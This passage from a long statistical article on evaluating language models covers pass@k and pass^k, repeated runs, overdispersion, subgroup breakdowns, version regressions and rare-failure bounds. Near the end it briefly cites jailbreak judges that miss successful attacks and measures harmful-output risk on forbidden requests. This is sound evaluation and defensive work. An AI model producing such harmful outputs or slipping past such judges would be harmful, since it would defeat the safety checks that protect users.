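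Epoch notes that 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon when it launched the index. The time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. At that rate, a model 20 points ahead could handle tasks about 16 times as long, and a model 10 points ahead could handle tasks about 4 times as long. Anyone who cares about task length should therefore see a 20-point gain as much more than twice a 10-point gain. Epoch accepts this, and says that a linear ECI doesn't make other quantities linear in ECI units.

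The original scale is preferable to 2^(*C*/5) mostly for convenience, because it gives every benchmark a simple logistic curve and the new scale would not. The logistic form has to work for some 40 benchmarks at once with one ability per model, which limits the choice of curve. But other S-shaped curves would probably fit about as well while stretching the two ends differently, and the newest models sit at the ends on most benchmarks.

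Many uses of the index don't need equal steps. Rescaling it so that the steps change size preserves the order of the models and their expected scores on each benchmark, but not claims about acceleration. Epoch reports that its method can reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it tested this on simulated data, where the scale can be made linear. With real models, an upward bend in the ECI is more convincing if it also appears in a quantity with its own units, such as task length or cost.

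Neither scale shows how high a model must score to be good enough for a given purpose. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

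## Asking the same question many times

The benchmark scores behind an index are themselves averages, often over a single attempt at each item. A wrong answer on one attempt may mean that the model can't do the item, or that it usually can but failed this time. More attempts help tell these cases apart. An item the model never gets right in ten fresh runs is at or near the limit of what it can do, while one it gets right seven times is within its ability and may only need a second try.

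Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) show in *Beyond the Singular* that generating several answers per item gives a more accurate benchmark score than generating one. They also use the share of correct answers to each prompt as a difficulty score, and map the prompts by difficulty and meaning to find errors in the benchmark. If a strong model gets one question wrong on every run but nearly always answers similar questions correctly, the answer key may be wrong and is worth checking.

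### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model answers a given item correctly with probability θ, independently on each run, and that θ differs from item to item. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, work with three averages over the items:

pass@1 = average of θ

pass^*k* = average of θ^*k*

pass@*k* = average of 1 − (1 − θ)^*k*

Here θ^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed and (1 − θ)^*k* is the chance that they all fail, so pass@*k* is the chance that at least one succeeds. Pass@*k* suits work where someone can easily check several answers and keep a good one, such as code that comes with tests, while pass^*k* suits work that has to be right every time.

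If we know pass@1, which we can call *p*, the other two measures have limited room to vary. Since θ is at most 1, θ^*k* can't exceed θ, and therefore pass^*k* can't exceed *p*. It can't fall below *p*^*k* either, because unequal items always raise the average of a power. For example, an item at 94% and an item at 100% average 97%. Their fourth powers are 78.1% and 100%, which average 89.0%, whereas two items at 97% would give 88.5%. (Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality.) The same argument applied to failures shows that the average chance of *k* failures in a row lies between (1 − *p*)^*k* and 1 − *p*. Therefore:

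*p*^*k* ≤ pass^*k* ≤ *p*

*p* ≤ pass@*k* ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.97 and *k* = 4, pass^4 must lie between 88.5% and 97%, and pass@4 between 97% and 99.9999%. If every item has the same θ, as with model A in the first section, pass^4 is at its minimum and pass@4 at its maximum. If the model always succeeds on some items and never on the rest, as with model B, both equal 97%. The gap between pass@*k* and pass^*k* therefore comes entirely from items that the model gets right on some runs and wrong on others. For *k* = 2, the gap is twice the average variance between runs, because 1 − (1 − θ)² − θ² = 2θ(1 − θ).

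We can't observe θ directly, only the number of right answers *y* in *m* runs. Substituting *y*/*m* for θ gives a biased result, making a model look more consistent than it is on pass^*k* and less capable than it is on pass@*k*. For example, if an item has θ = 0.5 and is run twice, the true chance of two successes is 25%, but (*y*/2)² is 1 a quarter of the time, 0.25 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 37.5%.

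The standard formula avoids the bias by averaging over every set of *k* runs out of the *m*. For pass^*k*, an item's score is the share of those sets in which every answer is right. With five right answers in six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and 5 of them contain only right answers, so the item scores 5/15, or 33%. The shortcut would give (5/6)^4, or 48%. For pass@*k*, the item's score is the share of sets with at least one right answer. Both formulas need at least *k* runs of every item.

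### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around repeated success on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple text and image prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three close variants that keep its logic but change the wording, objects or layout.

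| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | 96% to 98% |
| family pass@4 | 100% |
| family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that family pass^4 gives a model credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct, from four attempts at each of the four prompts. The top five average 85.8% on this measure. A reader who mistook it for ordinary pass^4 would find that result impossible, because ordinary pass^4 can't be lower than 88.5% when *p* is about 97%.

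Family pass^4 should therefore be compared with the chance of 16 successes. If every prompt had a θ of 0.97, it would be 0.97^16, or 61.4%. With the same average θ, the lowest possible value is 60.0%, which occurs when each family has three perfect prompts and one with a θ of 0.88. The highest is 97%, which occurs when 3% of families always fail and the rest never do. The average of 85.8% is within this range.

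Family pass@4 is harder to interpret because Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which could mean two things. If one right answer out of 16 is enough, a model could fail three of the four prompts in every family on every run and still score 100%. If the model has to solve each of the four prompts at least once, a score of 100% is much more impressive because it shows that the model can solve every prompt.

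The distinction affects how to read the Family Reliability Gap, which Kelly and colleagues calculate by subtracting family pass^4 from family pass@4. The gap ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. Under the looser rule, it includes both occasional failures on prompts that a model can get right and failures on variants that it can never get right. Pass@4 and pass^4 for individual prompts would separate the two.

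The published scores still allow a rough check of how the failures cluster. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and scored 92.4% on family pass^4. DeepMind ran each prompt six times, so about 72 of Astra's 3,264 answers were wrong. Astra failed the equivalent of about 10 families, or one for every seven wrong answers. If the errors had fallen at random, it would have failed about 41. Astra's errors are therefore heavily concentrated in a few families, although these totals can't show whether one prompt in a family always fails or several fail now and then.

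Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, losing the equivalent of about 27 families. Its pass@1 was about 96% or more, so it gave at most about five wrong answers per family lost. A prompt it always failed would contribute six wrong answers alone, so at least some of Carbon's losses must come from prompts it sometimes gets right. For those prompts, asking again or taking the majority of several answers could help.

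Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped far less on visual tasks than on tasks with text and symbols. We would expect roughly this if a model often misreads the same picture in the same way, because further reasoning would then start from the same mistake.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that DeepMind calculated the confidence intervals by redrawing whole families at random 10,000 times. Redrawing individual prompts would have made the intervals too narrow, because prompts with the same logic tend to fail together. With only 136 families, the standard error could be as large as 2.3 points for Astra's 92.4% and 3.4 points for Carbon's score.

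Rojas also points out that a model with 96–98% accuracy per try can fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% per step, the chance of completing a task drops below half at 23 steps. This calculation holds whether the model is more like A or B, provided that each step is a new item drawn independently, because B can run into an item it never gets right. Pass^*k* instead applies when the same item comes up *k* times.

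### How the choice of prompts affects the failure rate

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models gave a wrong answer in four tries. The panel consisted of GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and two versions of Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite). Each candidate prompt therefore had 20 chances to produce an error:

| Success rate of every panel model on the prompt | Chance that the prompt passes this filter |
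|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 97% | 46% |
| 80% | 99% |

A question that models almost never fail was unlikely to enter the exam. The designers also required the seeds to have "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd from such a capable model. Astra's failure rate of 2.2% per answer therefore applies to questions that people find easy but that some model had failed in mid-2026. Its rate on easy questions in general is probably lower, but the exam doesn't show how much lower.

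Without the filter, every model would answer most of the 544 prompts correctly every time, and the exam would need many thousands of prompts to distinguish the models. The filter doesn't undermine the finding that models with 96–98% pass@1 on these prompts lose up to a fifth of the families. But the size of the gap depends partly on how strict the designers chose to make the filter, and a stricter one would have produced a larger gap.

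The human results went through a filter that worked in the opposite direction. Faisal reports that each seed in the final set had correct answers from at least three of four human raters, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Even with that advantage, they scored below the top models' pass@1. Their 90.8% is not comparable with the models' family scores, which require 16 right answers.

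### More variation than independent trials predict

If every item had the same probability θ of a right answer and the trials were independent, the number of right answers per item would follow a binomial distribution. Real results usually vary more than that, which statisticians call overdispersion.

The Beta-Binomial model is a standard way to describe it. Instead of one θ for all items, it draws each item's θ from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average θ is α/(α + β). When α and β are both large, the items cluster tightly around that average. When both are small, most items lie close to 0 or 1. The variance of the number of right answers in *m* runs is:

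*m* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*], where *r* = 1/(α + β + 1)

Without the square bracket, this is the binomial variance. The quantity *r* is the intraclass correlation from the first section, which is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. For *p* = 0.97, the Beta-Binomial model fills in the range between them:

| *r* | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 99.9999% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 99.98% |
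| 0.5 | 93.9% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The difference grows quickly with the number of runs. The chance of 100 successes in a row is 4.8% if *r* is 0 and 86% if *r* is 0.5.

*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a workshop paper by Buran and Čadek for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, looks for overdispersion that remains after allowing for hard and easy tasks. They start from a Rasch model, which predicts an agent's chance of success from its ability minus the task's difficulty, much like Epoch's equation but without a separate slope for each benchmark. They then let the actual probability vary around that prediction, by an amount that one parameter, κ, controls. If the Rasch model gives two agents of equal ability a 50% chance on a task, then under a binomial model each would succeed on about half its runs. With strong overdispersion, one agent might succeed nearly every time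 and the other hardly ever.

Buran and Čadek tested this on AIME 2025, a set of 30 contest mathematics problems, and on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The Beta-Binomial version fitted the results markedly better on both. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which measures how well AI systems rediscover known software vulnerabilities over repeated passes, found the same pattern. Its Beta-Binomial model beat the binomial one by 155 points of expected log predictive density (a score for predicting data left out of the fit), with a standard error of 21.

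Buran and Čadek report that the agents' rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but they also found that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty. Repeated runs of one task partly duplicate each other, so the average score stays about the same but has less independent evidence behind it.

Suppose two agents score 80% and 70% on 30 problems with five runs each. If the 150 runs are treated as independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points and looks significant. But if *r*, the correlation between runs on the same problem, is 0.5, the 150 runs carry only as much information about the average as 50 independent ones. The standard error rises to nearly 9 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Both calculations rank the agents in the same order, but a high correlation between two analyses of the same data doesn't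 show that agents with similar scores would keep their places on a new set of tasks.

### How many runs to do, and what to record

The right number of runs depends on the purpose. For an average over *N* items with *m* runs each, the squared standard error is:

(variance between items + average variance between runs ÷ *m*) ÷ *N*

Extra runs shrink only the second term in the bracket. The two terms are equal when *m* is the variance between runs divided by the variance between items. Beyond that point, unlimited extra runs would reduce the standard error by at most 29%. The coding test in the first section had intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, which imply a ratio below 1, so even one run per item is past that point. For a single model's average on a test like that, adding items reduces the standard error more than adding runs.

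When two models answer the same questions, much of the variance between questions cancels out of the comparison, which changes the number of runs needed. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the noise from rerunning was about twice the noise from the choice of questions. The ratio of variances is then about 4, which suggests about four runs. When he compared saved versions of a model in training on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, the noise from rerunning was about six times the noise from the choice of questions. The same rule gives about 36 runs, which Wang calculates would cut the standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

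Finding which items a model can't do takes more runs than people might expect. If the model fails an item on all five runs, the upper limit on θ at 95% confidence is still 45%. After ten failures out of ten the limit is 26%, and after 20 out of 20 it is 14%. One way to reduce the number of runs is to run the whole test a few times and then repeat only the items the model failed. The estimate for those items should use only the new runs, because the items were chosen for their failures in the old runs and including those would make θ look too low.

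The simplest way to measure pass^*k* or pass@*k* is to run every item at least *k* times. When that is impractical, Tironi and colleagues fit a Beta distribution, or a mixture of several, to a few runs and use it to estimate both measures for larger *k*. They tested this on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 80 recorded runs per task. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when they used five runs to estimate results for *k* = 60. The errors are averages over pass^60 and a summary of pass@*k* for every *k* up to 60.

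| Test material | Using *y*/*m* directly | Using the fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics, first collection | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Contest mathematics, second collection | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 3,600 graduate-level questions | 13.7 | 1.4 |

The fitted distribution did best on the test with thousands of questions. On AIME 2025, with 30 problems and five runs each, its 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on average. Tironi and colleagues recommend the standard formula whenever there are at least *k* runs, because it was more accurate than the fit in every such comparison they made. They tested only reasoning benchmarks. Extrapolating to 60 successes in a row depends heavily on how many items have a θ of exactly 1 rather than 0.99, and five runs can barely distinguish the two. Much of the result therefore comes from the assumed curve, so the method is a poor guide to failures too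 rare to appear in a few runs.

The minimum record is the number of right answers and the number of runs for each item. A count of how many items had 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *m* right answers is enough to calculate pass@*k* and pass^*k* for every *k* up to *m*. Calculating family measures also requires each item's identity and family, because the count doesn't show which failures are in the same family.

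It also helps to keep one row per run, with the full output, the score, the exact prompt, the model version, the temperature and effort settings, and the time. The full output lets someone rescore the answer if the scoring rule is wrong. The time helps to check whether the runs were independent, since an hour-long fault can cause a cluster of failures unrelated to the items. Timeouts and refusals need their own codes, and the tester should decide before the first run whether they count as failures. If the tester silently drops them, an item on which the model times out half the time and otherwise answers correctly will show a perfect score.

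## Breaking the score down by kind of task and by item

Item-by-item records also show where a model's failures are. If we sort the items into groups, the average splits into one accuracy per group:

overall score = sum over the groups of (group's share of the items × accuracy in that group)

The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to choose the groups. Benchmark designers often label each question with a subject or a difficulty level. A company can sort its test items by product or type of customer. An algorithm can also form the groups. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, let an algorithm sort the 102 college physics questions in MMLU and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash name the groups. Converted from percentages to numbers of right answers, the results for two Qwen3 models are:

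| Group | Questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics | 23 | 15 | 17 |
| Classical physics | 21 | 10 | 13 |
| Physics phenomena and application | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| Special relativity | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Solid state physics | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Thermodynamics | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Electromagnetism | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 102 | 60 | 71 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues note that the smaller model scores lower overall but beats the larger one in electromagnetism (83.3% against 66.7%) and special relativity (71.4% against 57.1%). The gap is one question in electromagnetism and two in special relativity. With only six questions, as in electromagnetism, and an accuracy near 75%, each model's score has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 4 points would take almost 120 questions.

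The table has one large gap, in a group that accounts for eight of the 11 questions by which Qwen3-14B leads. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, although the largest of seven gaps always looks more impressive than one chosen in advance. A user can't tell from the group's name, "physics phenomena and application", what the smaller model is bad at, and would have to read the group's 17 questions to find out.

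Repeated runs don't make a small group of questions representative of its field. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, 50 times each on successive OpenAI models. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 24.0 points in law and fell by 27.5 points in military science. The sample has only six law questions and four military science questions, so these changes amount to about one and a half questions gained and one lost. Fifty runs measure accuracy on those ten questions well, but the questions are too few to show much about law or military science in general. Engineering, with 135 questions, rose by only 3.8 points but contributed 1.0 point of the 2.3-point overall gain, compared with 0.3 from law.

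### The same model on a different mix of items

The overall score depends on each group's share of the items, so it can change even if the model stays the same. Xu and Wu's SuperGPQA sample has 156 easy, 204 medium and 140 hard questions. The last column below shows what two of the models would score if half the questions were hard, a quarter medium and a quarter easy.

| | Easy | Middle | Hard | Score on the actual mix | Score with half hard |
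|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 63.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.4% | 72.6% | 53.3% | 67.1% | 62.9% |

Sol loses 4.2 points without any change in the model. If one report gave GPT-5.4's score on the actual mix and a later report gave Sol's score on the harder one, Sol would appear to be half a point worse, although it is at least as good in every group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. We can split the apparent change into two parts:

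change in score = sum of (change in share × old accuracy) + sum of (new share × change in accuracy)

Here the harder mix takes away 3.3 points and the better model adds 2.8.

The remedy is to give each kind of task the same share of the score for both models. Users can also set these shares to match their own work. This assumes that the questions in each group resemble the user's own, and it can magnify noise when a heavily weighted group has few questions. For example, a law firm that gave law half the weight would base half its score on six questions.

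### HARMONY, a measure of evenness

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a number, HARMONY, that measures how evenly a model performs across the groups in a benchmark. They calculated it for 36 open-weight models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They consider a benchmark's average more trustworthy if HARMONY is high on average and varies little between models. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compare every pair of questions by the probabilities the model assigns to possible words when answering them. A clustering algorithm then sorts similar questions into *k* groups, with *k* between 2 and 20.
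2. Calculate each group's share of the questions, *w*, and its accuracy, *a*. The overall accuracy is μ.
3. Give each group a closeness score, *K* = exp(−((*a* − μ)/*b*)²), which is 1 at the overall accuracy and falls towards 0 away from it. The bandwidth *b* sets how fast it falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the groups' accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points.
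4. Multiply *w* by *K* for each group and divide by the total, so that the results, *p*, add up to 1.
5. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, and divide it by ln *k*. The result is 1 if all groups have equal *p* and 0 if one group has everything.

Suppose three equal groups have accuracies of 60%, 80% and 100%. The overall accuracy is 80%, the median distance is 20 points, and *b* is 29.7 points. The closeness scores are 0.63, 1 and 0.63, which give *p* values of 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. Their entropy is 1.07, and dividing by ln 3 gives a HARMONY of 0.98. Here is the same calculation for some other cases:

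| Shares of the questions | Accuracies | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80%, 80%, 80% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 78%, 80%, 82% | 0.98 |
| Equal | 60%, 80%, 100% | 0.98 |
| Equal | 85%, 85%, 40% | 0.63 |
| Equal | 40%, 40%, 85% | 0.63 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.58 |

A spread of 4 points and a spread of 40 points receive the same HARMONY because the bandwidth grows in proportion to the spread, which is a serious weakness in a measure of evenness. HARMONY also cannot distinguish one weak group from one strong group. The last row has the lowest value even though every group's accuracy equals the average, because HARMONY is also higher when groups are closer in size. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intended this, but it means a low value could come from uneven accuracy, uneven group sizes or both.

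A high HARMONY value doesn't necessarily mean that a model does well. On MMLU's college biology questions, the smallest Qwen3 model has an accuracy of 47.2% and a HARMONY of 0.951, while the largest has 91.0% and 0.859. Applying the formula to the three biology groups listed with these results gives 0.64 for the smallest model, so the published 0.951 presumably comes from a different set of clusters.

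HARMONY values depend on the choice of clusters. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues formed the clusters with a separate text-comparison model, the new values correlated strongly with the originals (0.897) but differed from them by 0.109 on average. Averaging over models before comparing reduced the difference to 0.082. For comparison, the Qwen3 models average 0.854 in college biology and 0.753 in college physics, and the paper treats that gap of 0.101 as meaningful.

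Clusters also carry over from one model to another better on some benchmarks than on others. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how closely the similarities between questions for one model correlate with those for other models in the same family. The average correlation was 0.525 on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, but only 0.330 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on many subjects. A breakdown based on one model's clusters is therefore a weaker guide to another model on BoolQ than on PubMedQA.

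The best evidence for HARMONY is a pruning experiment. Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed between 5% and 50% of the questions in each benchmark, choosing questions that were very similar to others and removing more where HARMONY was low. Accuracy hardly changed on the benchmarks with high HARMONY, but it often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY. Heavier pruning alone could have caused this difference, so they repeated the experiment with the same share removed from every benchmark and found the same pattern. HARMONY therefore helps predict which averages are sensitive to the choice of questions, but the experiment can't show that the pruned mix of questions is better than the original.

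The paper's main example of a misleading benchmark, a set of school science questions called ARC-Easy, is also less clear than the abstract suggests. Biology makes up 24% of the questions in the paper's own breakdown, though the abstract describes the set as overwhelmed by biology. Qwen3-14B scores between 79.9% and 87.2% in each of the seven groups, so its overall score of 84.2% is a fair summary.

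HARMONY could be useful for screening when there are too many breakdowns to read, as with 36 models on 19 benchmarks. For a single benchmark, a table of the groups with their sizes and accuracies takes little more space than the score and shows which group is weak. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as a complement to such results.

### When a new version replaces an old one

Grouping can still hide changes, because gains and losses cancel within a group just as they do in the whole benchmark. Suppose an old and a new version of a model each answer 900 of 1,000 items correctly:

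| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 840 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The score is 90% both times, but 12% of the items have flipped. *Negative flip* is the usual term for an item that goes from right to wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as a share of the items the old version got right, which here is 60 of 900, or 6.7%.

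Someone who asks the model a wide variety of questions may not mind, since the gains make up for the losses. But if a company has built software around prompts that worked with the old version, the losses break things its customers use, and the gains may be on items it never built anything on.

A paired test compares the versions item by item. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a language model for Yiddish, uses a common one, McNemar's exact test, to compare that model with Llama 3.1 8B. The test uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. If neither model is better, each of these items is equally likely to favour either one. A gain of one point on 1,000 items is therefore convincing if 10 items were gained and none lost (*p* = 0.002), but not if 70 were gained and 60 lost (*p* = 0.43).

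For 60 gained and 60 lost, *p* is 1, so there is no evidence of a difference in average accuracy, but the versions may still behave differently.

The 120 flips do not prove that the versions differ either. If both versions have probability θ of succeeding on an item, single runs of each will disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ). If a model averages 90%, with a third of the variance between items and the rest between runs, rerunning the same version would flip 12% of the items. On the coding test in the first section, 59–95% of the variance was between items, so rerunning a model that averages 90% would flip between 1% and 7%.

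Rerunning a model on a small test can change its results on individual items in ways that look like the effect of an update. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 7 of 12 mathematics tasks correctly both before and after an update, but lost three tasks and gained three others. The paper interprets this as a hidden change in behaviour. In one test from *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had to reject 18 flawed items. It rejected nine on the first run and eight on the second, but its verdict changed on seven items without any update. Six changes among 12 tasks are therefore weak evidence that the update changed Gemini's behaviour.

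The solution is to run each item several times under both versions. Cacioli (2026) did this in *Beyond the Mean* with 2,000 multiple-choice questions and ten runs each. The paper uses a method from clinical psychology for judging whether a patient has really improved. The method divides each item's change by a standard error and counts the change as reliable if the result exceeds 1.96. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, while 11.0% of items improved and 10.3% deteriorated. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, while 15.3% of items improved and 12.7% deteriorated. Llama got worse in physics, and Qwen got worse in law.

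These counts are probably too high, especially for Llama. Cacioli used a single standard error for all items in a pair, and it was small because most items were always right or always wrong, so a difference of two right answers in ten was enough to count an item as changed. An item with a true success rate of 50% under both versions would show a difference that large about half the time. Noise is much less likely to explain the Qwen results, where the typical changed item moved by nine answers out of ten.

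Xu and Wu's study is more convincing because it used 50 runs per item and a stricter rule for counting an item as changed. The item's success rate had to move by at least 20 percentage points, and the change had to be significant after adjusting for the number of items tested. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026, changing only the model name in each request. Besides SuperGPQA, they used 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and the 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

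| Update | Test | Change in score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses, and so do the three direct comparisons between GPT-5.4 and Sol. To check for false alarms, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 results for each item, split them at random into two groups as if they came from two versions, and repeated this 1,000 times. In at least 95% of these shuffles, no item counted as changed.

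They also checked how well one run per version would have detected reliable changes. Across all nine comparisons, 457 items had reliably changed. Single runs showed a flip in the same direction for 207 of them (45%), no flip for 232, and a flip in the opposite direction for 18. Only about half of the 396 flips in single runs matched a reliable change. Flips from single runs are therefore reasonable for choosing which items to rerun, but they are a poor way to identify regressions.

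Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests with many items that the models sometimes get right and sometimes wrong, so the percentages in the table don't apply to benchmarks in general. They rejected popular tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond because at most 27% of the items they sampled were like that. We expect fewer changes on those tests.

Item-level results can also show what kind of failure has increased. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that allows differences in surface format. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under the strict rule and by 0.04 points under the loose one. These formatting failures would matter to a company whose software parses the model's output, but hardly at all to a person reading the replies.

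### Outcomes with more than two categories

Scoring answers only as right or wrong is often too coarse, because it treats all errors alike. Suppose a model that should classify a borrower as "medium" risk does so 90% of the time and otherwise answers "high". A new version also answers "medium" 90% of the time, but its errors are all "low". The accuracy is the same, but the bank now risks lending too much instead of turning away good customers.

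The total variation distance measures such changes. If the old version gives outcome *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and the new version with probability *q*ᵢ, then:

total variation distance = ½ × sum over the outcomes of |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. It also equals the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. In the invented example above, it is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.

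Garcia-Lorite and Merino use this distance to compare response distributions. In their borrower test, every observed error was "high", so the only two outcomes were "medium" and "high". The distance between two wordings is therefore the difference in their error rates, and the distance from a model that always answers "medium" is the error rate. For the wording that asked for the classification first, both distances depend on whether the scorer reads the whole reply.

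Their other experiment has no right answer. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to name the best music album ever, and then added a statement about the user before the question. These are the results of 50 runs each at a temperature of 0.8:

| Statement | Most common answer | Distance from no statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | *The Dark Side of the Moon*, 90% | |
| "I am a male." | *The Dark Side of the Moon*, 92% | 0.02 |
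| "I am a female." | *The Dark Side of the Moon*, 100% | 0.10 |
| "I am nigerian." | *The Dark Side of the Moon*, 80% | 0.20 |
| "I am American." | *Abbey Road*, 64% | 0.54 |
| "I don't like Pink Floyd." | *Abbey Road*, 58% | 0.72 |
| "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon." | *Abbey Road*, 86% | 0.90 |

Small distances need careful interpretation because two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly. With 50 runs and a 90–10 split, chance produces an average distance of about 0.05. The result for men is well within what chance could produce, and the result for women is borderline at this temperature.

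The distance doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. "I don't like Pink Floyd" produced a large distance, 0.72, but the probabilities behind it show that the model still recommended a Pink Floyd album in 18% of runs. The results also depend on how the prompts are sent. Garcia-Lorite and Merino normally sent the statement and the question as separate prompts. At a temperature of 2.0, the model sometimes still named *The Dark Side of the Moon* to a user who had said they disliked it. When the statement and question were in one prompt, the model didn't name the album in any of 300 runs.

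Measuring the distance between two samples of answers requires sorting the answers into categories first. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for an answer in exactly 20 words, 50 runs at a temperature of 0.8 produced 23 different texts, all naming the same album. Treating each text as a separate outcome would make almost any two samples look different.

For a test with many items, it is best to calculate the distance for each item and then average the distances. If the 120 flipped items in the earlier example had moved between always right and always wrong, and the others had stayed the same, the average distance would be 0.12. Pooling all the answers first would give 0, because the gains and losses would cancel. The item-by-item average tends to overstate change, because chance differences never cancel, so it needs to be compared with the same average calculated between two sets of runs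 from the old version.

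## Estimating how often rare failures occur

Item-by-item records describe only the failures that happened during the test, and a small test will usually miss the rarest failures. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query would happen about once a day in a service that answers a million queries a day. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, the same failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

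### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

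*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 313 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 3/313, or almost 1%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

The limit applies only to what the trials sampled. If the trials were 313 answers to one prompt, it applies to the failure rate for that prompt. If they were single answers to 313 prompts drawn at random from a company's traffic, it applies to the average failure rate across that traffic. If someone wrote the 313 prompts by hand, the result gives no limit for the traffic.

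The rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *s*). *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its three-judge system missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human labellers identified. At that miss rate, 313 trials with no detected failures give a limit of about 1.3%. If nobody has measured *s*, the limit can't be calculated. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges for agents that handle transactions, notes that one judge's reported failure rate of 0% doesn't bound the true rate without independent human labels.

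### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Query risk is the probability that a model gives a harmful output to one fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured it for five small open-weight models on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a set of requests that the major AI companies forbid. They used the requests as written, with no jailbreak.

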